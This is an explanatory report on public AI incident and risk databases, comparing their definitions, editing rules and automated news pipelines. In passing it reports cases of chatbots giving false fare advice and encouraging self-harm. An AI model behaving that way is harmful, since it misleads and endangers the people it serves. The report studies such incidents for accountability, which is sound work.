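# Living evidence databases for AI risk and who curates them

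## What living evidence databases are and which ones cover AI risk

A living evidence database is a public, structured collection of evidence that its curators keep updating after its first release. Curators decide what goes into the database and how to describe it. Several such databases cover the risks of artificial intelligence. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AIAAIC Repository collect news of harm in which AI systems played a part. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that researchers and others have described in publications. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects facts about AI models, and several organisations track how well those models do on tests. Small teams curate most of these collections, and much of the public discussion about how often AI causes harm depends on their choices.

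A report that isn't updated goes out of date fast in this field. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 14,557 entries in late April 2026 and about 19,533 on 1 December, an increase of about a third. The AIID, where people write the entries, grows more slowly. Its lead editor counted 148 new entries for May, June and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Not all of the new entries describe new harm, because editors also work through old news. One of the 148 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, allegedly on a lead from facial recognition.

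The other reason for such databases is that most AI harm is never reported to an authority that could count it. US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents and accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. AI had no such requirement when the AI Incident Database's founders wrote its *Initial Collection Methodology*, so they relied on incidents notorious enough to reach the popular or research press. They ask readers to treat the collection as one of "public incidents", a smaller set than all the incidents known to people in the industry, and nobody knows how much harm it leaves out.

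### One event and its records

*Incident 639* in the AI Incident Database is an example of what these databases contain. It describes how Jake Moffatt, a Canadian, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers in November 2022. The chatbot gave inaccurate information and Moffatt overpaid. A small claims tribunal later ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and court fees, and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The entry qualifies most of this account with "reportedly" and "allegedly".

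Incident 639 is a record, meaning the curator's own entry for the event. It is supported by six reports, the source documents that serve as evidence, from The Register, Ars Technica, The Washington Post, Forbes, the BBC and PYMNTS. Each report has its own number. Forbes' *What Air Canada Lost In 'Remarkable' Lying AI Chatbot Case* (2024), for example, is report 6091. Atherton and McGregor (2026) write in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that a report "is evidence", whereas a record is an editorial synthesis. A later article about the same event is therefore normally added as a report under the existing record. The sixth report on the Air Canada case fits this rule only loosely, because it is a 2025 article about a Lloyd's of London insurance product for losses from AI malfunctions.

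*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 AIID incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Mistaking the number of reports for the number of incidents would therefore overstate the incident count by a factor of about four.

Records also carry labels from a taxonomy, a defined set of categories. Software has classified incident 639 as "Misinformation" in the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy, and labeled it as caused by the AI system, unintentional, and occurring after deployment. The categories can change between versions. The note beside these labels gives the number of subdomains as 23, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now lists 24.

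The OECD's AIM also records this case, as *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024). Software wrote AIM's summary and the paragraph justifying the event's classification as an incident, whereas a named person edited the AIID's version. AIM uses a different taxonomy, which labels the harm "economic/property" and "reputational". The AIID dates the case to 11 November 2022, following its rule that the date of the event comes first, while AIM dates it to 15 February 2024, the year of the press coverage. A chart of AI incidents by year would therefore place the case in 2022 or 2024, depending on which database it used.

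Because live records keep changing, researchers usually work from a snapshot, a dated copy that stays fixed. Atherton and McGregor warn that a snapshot may lag behind the live site, and they tell editors to check the site before changing anything. As a result, three papers from spring 2026 give different sizes for the AIID. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) worked with 1,200 entries, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* cited 1,366 incidents, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460. All three figures could be correct, but a figure from a living database means little without a date.

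### What one row stands for

The quickest way to tell these databases apart is to ask what a single row stands for.

A row in the AIID is something that happened to someone, with an AI system implicated in actual or near harm. A row in AIM is a cluster of news articles about one event, which may be an incident or a hazard. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. It has become more careful about what it claims these rows show. In April 2026 its front page introduced AIM as an automated monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources", but by December it called AIM an "automated media discourse monitor", meaning that it tracks what the press talks about. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is broader than both, because it includes controversies and accepts cases involving algorithms or automated processes that are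 not AI.

Each row in the MIT AI Risk Repository records a risk as a publication describes it, along with the paper's title and authors, a quotation and a page number. The risk need not have occurred. The row is evidence that someone thought the risk worth writing down. A risk may appear in many rows because many writers repeat it, or in none because nobody has written about it yet.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) covers the technology rather than harm, and each row is a machine learning model. For many purposes the most important field is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Capability trackers use a smaller unit, one model's score on one test. Some curators combine many such scores into a capability index, a single number for each model.

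| Database | One row | Curator | Begun | Latest size | Source of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | An event with alleged harm or near harm | Responsible AI Collaborative | 2020 (public launch) | Record numbers up to 1618, end of July 2026 | Atherton |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | A cluster of news articles on an incident or hazard | OECD | 2023 | About 19,533, 1 December 2026 | OECD |
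| AIAAIC Repository | An incident or controversy | AIAAIC, founded by Charlie Pownall | 2019 | 1,478 entries in a dataset of March 2026 | *When AI Fails, What's Next?* |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk described in a publication | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2024 | More than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| Data on AI Models | A machine learning model | Epoch AI | Documentation from July 2025 | More than 2,000 models | Epoch AI |
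| Capability trackers | A model's score on a test | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and others | Varies | No common count | – |

The figures in the last two columns are not directly comparable across rows. AIM's total is twelve times the AIID's partly because it includes hazards, which made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries, more than a third, when *A pragmatic classification framework* broke them down in the spring. Some hazards are not events in the ordinary sense. On 1 December 2026, for example, AIM's newest entries included a warning from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI might one day make asset prices collapse. The AIID's figure is slightly too high because it is the highest record number, and the editors retire duplicate records and redirect their numbers.

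*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. The study took all three incident databases as they stood in early September 2026, kept only the AIM entries in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM alone. This reduces AIM's lead over the two hand-curated databases combined to roughly two to one. Automated collection evidently picks up many incidents that human editors miss or pass over. Some of AIM's additional incidents may be an artefact of how news is written, since *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that AIM tends to mix composite stories with discrete incidents, and no merging procedure will separate those perfectly.

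The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a sister project of the Risk Repository, takes its incidents from the AIID and uses large language models to sort them into several taxonomies. It is therefore not a fourth independent count, and its agreement with the AIID on the number of incidents is not further evidence for that number. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), *Time* magazine and the 2026 *World Disasters Report* have drawn on its results.

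### Where the idea came from

In *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's launch announcement for the AIID, the machine learning engineer Sean McGregor named two models for the database. One was aviation, which distinguishes accidents from incidents. Accidents involve loss of life or substantial damage, while incidents only raise the risk of an accident. For example, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them first. McGregor attributed an eightyfold fall in deaths since 1970 to decades of improvements prompted by incidents. The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which then held more than 141,000 publicly disclosed software flaws. CVE gives each flaw one consistent identifier so that everyone discussing it can be sure they mean the same flaw, and the AIID numbers its incidents for the same purpose.

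Only part of aviation's model of incident reporting transfers to AI. Aviation has compulsory reporting and agreed definitions, whereas computer scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about what AI is. The AI Incident Database therefore accepts or rejects reports under a set of rules that its editors keep extending. NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, like the AI database, merges several reports into one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that, according to NASA, these reports cannot show the total frequency of incidents or establish a stable trend. Those limits apply even though aviation has agreed definitions, so they should also apply to press reports about AI.

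Medicine provides another kind of precedent, the living systematic review. This is a study of all the evidence on a question, and its authors repeat the search and update the review on a stated schedule. The model is more useful for a catalogue of publications, such as MIT's, than for a collection of news.

The AIID's first records came from private lists of links to stories of AI failure, kept by two researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) dates the start of collecting to around 2018, and the AI Incident Database's *Blog* dates the public launch to November 2020. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, searched Google using keywords from the links, opened results that looked relevant in the top three pages, and kept those with good information about the event. Yoon also added other incidents found along the way and left out some results that were hypothetical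 or academic or had caused no real harm.

This was a sensible way to begin with almost no staff, but it limited the first collection to what two people had happened to notice and what Google ranked highly for the same words. Failures that were unlike any on the lists, or that the press had covered in other languages, were unlikely to get in. The methodology page still describes the database as "dominated" by this first collection, which is very unlikely to still be true. The first set held a little over 1,000 reports, and the AI Incident Database's *About* page now credits Atherton alone with 3,336. The database is therefore still influenced by a single person's searches, now Atherton's.

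Others also gave lists, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and Charlie Pownall. Jeremy Singer-Vine, a data journalist quoted by beSpacific, says Pownall founded AIAAIC in 2019. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, AIAAIC began that June as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource. The two hand-curated incident databases therefore share some origins, so their agreement about early cases is weaker confirmation than it seems.

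### Databases on a single subject

General databases cover many kinds of failure in little detail, and some curators have responded by covering one kind thoroughly. The Agent Incident Registry is limited to AI agents, systems that take actions such as editing files or moving money rather than only producing text. Its curators require fields that describe the mechanism by which the agent failed. According to their comparison, this information is partial in the AIID and depends on optional taxonomies, while AIM, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker have no explicit place for it. Counting how many agents failed in the same way requires these fields in every record, but curators of a general database cannot easily make them compulsory when some records concern incidents such as a forged photograph.

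The MITRE Corporation maintains MITRE ATLAS, which covers deliberate attacks on AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists it among the places where people can report such attacks, whichever company made the system. This makes it more like the CVE list than a collection of news, since people who see an attack can report it themselves.

Neither is the only database to cover its subject. Of the 148 records that the AIID's editors added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed 11 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Another 25 concerned political influence operations, many of which involved faked videos of politicians, and 19 concerned false material in court filings, journalism and other formal records. McGregor lists spin-off databases on specific types of incident among the projects the AIID would like funding for.

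## How incident databases decide what counts as an incident

Inclusion criteria are the written rules for deciding which events belong in a database, and the three general incident databases have quite different ones. The AIID has a long guide for human editors, while the OECD's AIM uses software to apply a definition of a few lines to the news. AIAAIC has the widest scope. As a result, an attempted fraud may be an incident in the AIID but only a hazard in AIM, and AIAAIC may accept a data leak that the AIID rejects.

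### The AI Incident Database's five questions

The AIID defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". The word "alleged" makes the definition easier to meet, because editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that an event meets the stricter definition.

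In the second version of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor break the decision into five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? It can be a single occurrence or a traceable series, but a general risk, trend or criticism is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, as long as the source establishes that AI was involved.
3. Did the AI system help to produce the harmful event?
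4. Was there harm or credible near harm? The editor must be able to name an affected person, property interest, institution or social system, and a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience.
5. Is the evidence good enough? The core of the event needs the backing of one source or more, and the editor must be able to express any uncertainty without speculating.

To decide whether an AI system contributed to a harm, editors use what lawyers call a but-for test. If the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, the event is not an AI incident. The system does not have to be the only or main cause, and it does not have to malfunction. For example, a scam that uses a cloned voice is an AI incident even if the cloning software worked as designed.

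A but-for test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) argues that the answer may be impossible to obtain, not just unpublished. The company running the system may have kept poor logs or lost them, so even compulsory reporting would leave gaps. Much also depends on how narrowly an editor describes the harm. Fraudsters impersonated people by telephone long before voice cloning, so a victim might have lost the money anyway, but not to that particular imitation of a relative's voice. The guide's phrase "this specific harm" favours the narrower description, under which more events count as incidents.

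An event counts as near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something independent of the system broke the chain. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this condition, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because its safeguard worked as designed. Without this condition, every machine that correctly stopped itself would add to its maker's incident count. The condition also excludes some useful information, since a safeguard that activates every week is a sign of trouble.

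It's unclear how the condition applies to people whose job is to supervise the machine. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows, so a safety driver who brakes in time could be either an outside rescuer or part of the system. Paeth and colleagues cite an early record in the database, number 8, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, as an example of near harm.

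Editors also work from a list of presumptive exclusions, meaning kinds of material that they leave out of the incident collection unless a source documents a concrete event that passes the causal and harm tests. The list covers:

- forecasts, thought experiments and speculative scenarios
- general criticism of a product or technology
- model errors that stay inside testing or a private draft
- demonstrations of an attack that lead to no real harm or near harm
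- routine downtime
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the intended use of some data
- aggregate claims that nobody can resolve into identifiable events

The harm threshold is fairly low. A court filing that was later corrected, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation may qualify.

Some of the excluded material enters the database as an "issue", an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". McGregor and colleagues introduced the category in December 2022 because reports that failed the incident test had piled up in the review queue. They called the incident definition "eventy" and gave examples of what it excluded, including a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" said to press charges with 97% accuracy and research in which small alterations to a street sign fooled machine learning algorithms. Both pointed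 to a possible harm, but neither described anyone the AI had harmed.

### The OECD's definitions

The OECD counts something as an AI incident if the development or use of an AI system, or a malfunction in one, "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four types of harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists them as:

- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group
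- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has almost the same definition, except that the AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Both definitions apply to an "event, circumstance or series of events".

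Several of these words are looser than their AIID counterparts. A circumstance need not have happened on any particular day, and neither "indirectly" nor "plausibly" has a stated limit. Some of this looseness has a good reason. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months over terms that regulators in different countries could share, and they left each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. But no regulator narrows the definitions before AIM's software applies them to news stories, which is how Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about asset prices could enter AIM. AIID editors would presumably exclude it as a forecast.

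The two organisations also classify near misses differently. The AIID counts them as incidents, but under the OECD's definition they can only be hazards, because an incident requires actual harm. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AIID would harmonise its issues with the OECD's hazards, but the October 2026 guide still uses the word "issue". Renaming the category wouldn't make the two match, because the OECD's hazards include near misses and the AIID's issues mostly don't. Anyone who compares "incidents" across the two databases is therefore comparing harm and near misses in the AIID with harm alone in the OECD's database.

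### AIAAIC's wider scope

In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites the public to submit any "incident and/or controversy" driven by, or merely "relating to", AI, algorithms or automation. The form refers people to a user guide for the review criteria. AIAAIC is particularly interested in cases where the technology has caused demonstrable harm, or where the perceived opacity of the system or its governance has contributed to a controversy or backlash. The form has a field for "actual or potential" impacts, so a submission need not allege that harm has already happened.

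"Relating to" is a much weaker condition than the AIID's but-for test. Including algorithms and automation also removes the need to settle whether a system is really AI, which can be hard to establish from outside. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) took 202 privacy and ethical cases from AIAAIC's collection. Its sample included both confirmed harms and risks that were under government investigation or had drawn public criticism.

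AIAAIC defines an incident narrowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". The paper describes the OECD's definition as broader than either AIAAIC's or the AIID's, which is fair, since the OECD's includes circumstances and series of events. AIAAIC's repository still has the broader entry criteria, because a case that doesn't meet its definition of an incident may be included as a controversy.

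AIAAIC has another way of separating actual from potential harm. Its founder, Charlie Pownall, co-wrote *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* with Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024). Annotators using the taxonomy mark each harm in a case as "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it has occurred, and as "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely, so one case can contain both. The AIID and the OECD instead make one decision for the whole record.

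### Five cases under the three rules

The table below applies the three sets of criteria to the same five cases. Atherton and McGregor discuss all five kinds of case in the guide, so the results for the AIID are fairly secure. The results for the OECD and AIAAIC are inferences from the wording of their definitions and, for AIAAIC, its submission form.

| Case | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
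| A lawyer files a court document containing a citation that a chatbot invented | Incident | Incident if a party loses money or suffers a breach of rights; otherwise unclear | Eligible |
| A bank clerk stops a victim from sending money to scammers who have cloned a voice | Incident, as near harm | Hazard, unless the victim's distress counts as harm to health | Eligible, with a potential financial harm |
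| Researchers attack a model in a laboratory and there is no victim | Issue | Hazard if the attack could plausibly cause harm outside | Unclear; eligible if a controversy follows |
| A chatbot goes offline for thousands of users | Outside scope, unless the outage has serious consequences | Outside scope, unless the outage leads to one of the four harms | Unclear; eligible if a backlash follows |
| Conventional weaknesses in access controls expose staff data at a company's AI programme | Outside scope, because AI did not cause the leak | Unclear; depends on what counts as "development" | Probably eligible, because the leak relates to AI |

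The citation case qualifies for the AIID because the error entered a consequential legal process. If the lawyer had caught the mistake in a private draft, editors would normally have treated it as a product error or an issue. Once the document is with the court, they can list the court, the client, the other parties or the integrity of the judicial process as harmed. The case is harder to fit into the OECD's four types of harm. If the judge notices the invented citation at once and nobody loses any money, the filing has still wasted the court's time and may have broken professional rules, but those rules don't obviously protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. Readers could disagree about whether to call this harm to a community, call it a hazard or leave it out.

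The bank clerk's case is the one most likely to distort comparisons between databases. It adds one to the AIID's incident count and nothing to AIM's, even though nobody disputes the facts and the curators may agree about how serious the event was. Whether the AIID counts the event also depends on who or what stopped the transfer. The clerk is independent of the voice-cloning system, and so presumably is the bank's fraud-detection software. If a warning built into the cloning tool had stopped the scam, the event would usually not qualify, because the warning would be a safeguard.

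A laboratory attack can become an incident even if it fails. Atherton and McGregor let editors classify an attempt as near harm when an attacker goes after a real target, harm is credible, and a failed step or outside intervention prevents it. They tell editors not to count every blocked probe as near harm, but editors still have to judge which attempts came close enough.

The AIID does not count a chatbot outage as an incident just because thousands of people complain. The outage must have a consequence such as an interruption to emergency care or a material financial loss. This requirement will become harder to apply as people rely on chatbots for more important work. An hour-long outage might be a nuisance to a student but a real loss to a business that has automated its customer service, and the press may report only that the service was down.

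The databases differ most on the leak. For the AIID, AI was the purpose of the programme, but ordinary access controls were the mechanism of harm. The OECD's definition includes harm that the *development* of an AI system indirectly leads to. If the company had gathered the data to train a model, a reader could argue that development led to a privacy violation. Another could reply that any badly secured database would have leaked the same way. The definition has no but-for test to settle the argument.

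### Where one event ends and another begins

After deciding that an event qualifies, editors still have to decide how much of it to put in one record. Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID when it held more than 750 incidents, looking for cases that were hard to handle with its editing methods.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process, and so when the incident began. Its end is also unclear, because the accusations left families with severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care. The AIID covers the scandal in a single record, number 101, although an editor could defend treating each family as a separate incident. Under the current guide, editors date such an episode from the first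 documented harm. This is sensible, but it means that a chart of incidents by year shows several years of harm in a single year.

Repeated failures are a separate problem, because the same AI system may fail many people in nearly the same way. A language model with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes things up. The AIID has separate records for some Tesla accidents, including a pile-up in a tunnel, but its record 711 is about a US regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports often group such accidents together without the details an editor would need to tell them apart. The number of events a record covers then depends on how journalists and investigators happened to group them.

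Some harms appear only across a whole population. Incident 348 is the allegation that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. No single viewer was clearly harmed by a video they might have watched anyway, but the pattern could still damage public debate. Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chooses to index such cases even though they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Under the more restrictive October 2026 guide, if a source gives only an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity, editors should file it as an issue until they can identify the underlying events. Editors might well file a new case like incident 348 as an issue under that rule.

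The AIID groups similar events under a known incident as "variants", so that a single recurring fault doesn't fill the database with near-identical entries. A variant is a distinct event that involves the same AI system as the known incident and has similar causes and harms. When McGregor and colleagues proposed the term, they expected generative AI to cause a near-vertical rise in new incidents. They also hoped to gather large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use for safety testing.

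But editors often lack the information to apply this strict definition. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two as related incidents instead. For example, lawyers who file invented citations don't always disclose which tool they used, so two such filings would normally get separate records even if the same chatbot made the same mistake in both. Editors may also create a new record when grouping would hide different victims, places or official responses. A rise in the number of records about a type of failure can therefore reflect missing technical details as well as more failures.

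Influence campaigns need another rule, because they contain many smaller acts. Editors may treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident if the same people ran it with the same tools, targets and objective. They may also give an event within the campaign its own record if it has, for example, a date, a victim or a consequence that is useful to look up separately. In 2024 the database already had records of both kinds, including some on long-running Russian disinformation efforts and one on a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating a record for every post or image, and they tell editors to link a campaign to its constituent events. Having both records helps readers, but anyone who counts both without checking the links will count the same harm twice.

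Incident records differ enormously in how much harm they contain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found twelve incidents for 2025, of which six concerned individual people, three were safety tests and three were composite stories about a wider pattern. The model estimated that the twelve records together contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories.

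The three safety tests would be hard to admit today, because errors that stay within testing are now presumptively excluded. Atherton and McGregor apply the current guide to new records and those under active revision, and leave broad clean-up of old records to separate projects. The AIID therefore contains records that its editors have accepted under different rules since 2020, which is another reason to be careful with its long-term trends.

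### The case for narrow and for wide criteria

Narrow criteria make records easier to check and compare. If every record describes a specific event with an identifiable victim, a reader can check the sources to see whether it happened. Li and colleagues wanted such records when they assembled 499 generative AI incidents to study who gets hurt and how. They took cases from the AIID and AIAAIC but left out AIM because it defines incidents more broadly and software curates it.

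The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown applies a stricter test than the AI Incident Database (AIID). It requires an entity that experienced a harm event or issue that analysts can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. According to the AIID's page about the CSET labels, not every AIID incident meets this test.

Narrow criteria leave out slow harm. Li and colleagues point out that a database of single events is unlikely to register the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, or AI's contribution to global warming, because these can be measured only over months or years. *A pragmatic classification framework* recommends surveys and data from AI providers for harms that are too common, diffuse or private for individual reports. Those would probably measure such harms better than any collection of news stories, so the omission isn't necessarily a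 reason to widen the database. But if nobody carries out the surveys, readers may take a lack of recorded incidents to mean that no harm occurred.

The best argument for wide criteria is that they give people time to act. Engineers who read about the altered street sign can fix the weakness before it causes a car to drive through a junction. Wide criteria also help counter secrecy. Abercrombie and colleagues note that developers and deployers have little incentive to admit to harm unless the law requires it. People affected by an opaque system may be unable to show what it did to them, so a public controversy could be the only sign of harm. AIAAIC can record that controversy, while AIID editors, who ask for a specific event and a causal role for AI, may have to reject it or file it as an issue.

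Wide criteria make totals much harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework* reports a search of AIM for the same kind of chatbot case, which found 77 matching entries for 2025. Removing composite stories and duplicates left three individual cases. The duplicates come from the way AIM collects news rather than from its definitions, but composite stories are to be expected when a "circumstance" can qualify. Admitting controversies is a further weakness because a database's contents then depend on what people get angry about.

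It seems better for a database to collect a wide range of events and label them precisely, because users can filter out hazards and issues but can't recover events that nobody recorded. The AIID and the OECD have both moved in this direction by using two categories each, but neither has a separate category for near misses. The AIID groups them with harm, and the OECD groups them with possible future harm. CSET's taxonomy distinguishes harm events, near misses and issues, but by 2024 annotators had applied it to only 214 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents.

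## How incident reports are found, checked and labelled

The AIID and AIM apply their inclusion criteria only to stories that have reached them. People send stories to the AIID, and an editor builds each record by hand. AIM uses software for almost every step, from finding the news to writing the summary. These differences affect how many events each database holds, how soon events appear in it and what kinds of mistakes it contains.

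Atherton and McGregor use a real court filing as a recurring example in their guide for AIID editors. On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that contained legal errors generated by AI.

### A court filing enters the AI Incident Database

The process starts when someone submits a source. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles about incidents that they come across. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to cover news in other languages.

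Named contributors have made an average of 40 submissions each, but a few people submit most of the reports. Atherton's 3,336 reports would be about two thirds of the submissions from named contributors, although the two counts have different dates.

The editor first enters the source as a report, with its title, author, date, web address and full text. The submission form can fetch some of this automatically, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check the result against the original. Editors may remove adverts and menus but must not reword the story.

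An editor then checks for duplicates. For the bankruptcy motion, this would mean searching for the firm, the court, the case name and distinctive phrases from the article. If the AIID already has a record of the event, the article becomes another report under that record. An editor who can't tell whether the event is already recorded should keep the report and ask for an editorial review.

This search gets harder as the database grows. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would link each new report to existing incidents whose descriptions have a similar meaning. This should help when two journalists describe one event in different words. An editor would still have to decide whether similar reports describe the same event, because stories about different lawyers using invented citations can read almost identically.

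If the event is new, the editor chooses a baseline report, the source that establishes the record, which doesn't have to be the earliest article. Editors prefer a public primary document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, and then independent journalism with clear sourcing. A social media post is acceptable if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it. Between equally good sources, editors take the earliest one without a paywall. Atherton and McGregor advise combining primary documents with journalism, because an institution may report reliably what it did but protect itself when describing who was responsible.

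The editor then dates the incident by the first of these that the evidence supports:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date when harm first occurred in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a connected series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the date of the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the baseline report

The motion is easy to date because a court document gives the day of filing, but many other cases are harder. If a record is dated by a lawsuit, the date may be years after the harm, and anyone who downloads only the date column can't tell which rule the editor used. Any explanation is in the editor's note.

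Next the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor adds "allegedly" to claims in a pending lawsuit, but can omit it for facts that a company has admitted or a court has found. The editor also fills in four fields: who developed the AI system, who deployed it, who suffered or nearly suffered harm, and which systems were involved. Most entries pair a specific name with a general class. For example, the editor lists both "Sullivan & Cromwell" and "law firms" as deployers, so that a researcher can find every case involving a law firm without knowing the firms' names. If nobody has disclosed which tool made the errors, the editor must not guess its developer, for example from the law firm's list of clients.

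Before publication, the editor works through a twelve-item checklist, including confirming that the event isn't already in the database, that a source supports the date and that the title doesn't go beyond the sources. Editors who have used AI tools for research must open every source and check that each quotation, date and link is real.

All this helps keep the record faithful to its sources, but if an article is mistaken, a faithful record of it will be too. Atherton and McGregor also don't say how often two editors would treat the same story the same way, which would be useful to know because the guide leaves a lot to judgement.

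Editors put most of their effort into research rather than writing. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes what slows them down. Atherton mentioned working out the order of events, who deployed the technology and exactly who was harmed. Kate Perkins, another editor, mentioned the time it takes to find the first date of harm and the system's developer. Janet Schwartz had the most difficulty when a report covered one part of a bigger story, because the editor then had to search related articles to find the original event.

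### How AIM processes the news

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD describes five steps:

1. **Retrieval.** The software collects events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.
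2. **Filtering events.** A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. **Voting by article.** The same two models classify each article in the event from its own text. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common classification wins. An event labelled as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles come out as hazards.
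4. **Description.** A third model, o3-mini, reads the top three articles, each from a different outlet, and writes the title, summary and labels for harm, severity, country and affected groups. The software ranks articles by their outlets' standing in their own countries.
5. **Grouping.** The software compares the new summary with those already in AIM. It finds the ten closest, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM gets a new entry.

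For the last step, the software turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the right match is only the eleventh closest, o3-mini never receives it. This could easily happen with deepfake scams, for example, because AIM may have dozens of entries with nearly the same summary.

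The vote among articles is a sensible check, because a short event summary may leave out the detail that makes a story an incident. The check is weaker when several outlets print the same agency story, because their votes aren't independent. It also can't restore an event that GPT-4o mini wrongly removed at the start, because only the remaining events are processed further.

#### The four-day window

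The software runs every day on events that are one to four days old and adds new articles to each event for four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage, and warns that articles published later are likely to end up as a separate event.

Suppose newspapers report in April that a lawyer's court filing contains invented citations, then report in June that a judge has fined the lawyer, and a magazine revisits the case in November. An AIID editor would put all three articles under one record. AIM could produce three entries, because the June and November articles arrive long after the window has closed. The grouping step should catch some of these duplicates, but a summary about a fine may not look much like one about invented citations.

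#### How many entries a day, and how many are wrong?

The OECD says that about 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards for AIM, but just below that it gives an average of 30 a day. AIM's total grew by about 4,976 between late April and 1 December 2026, or roughly 23 a day. The OECD is also reprocessing older entries, so this increase isn't an exact count of new events.

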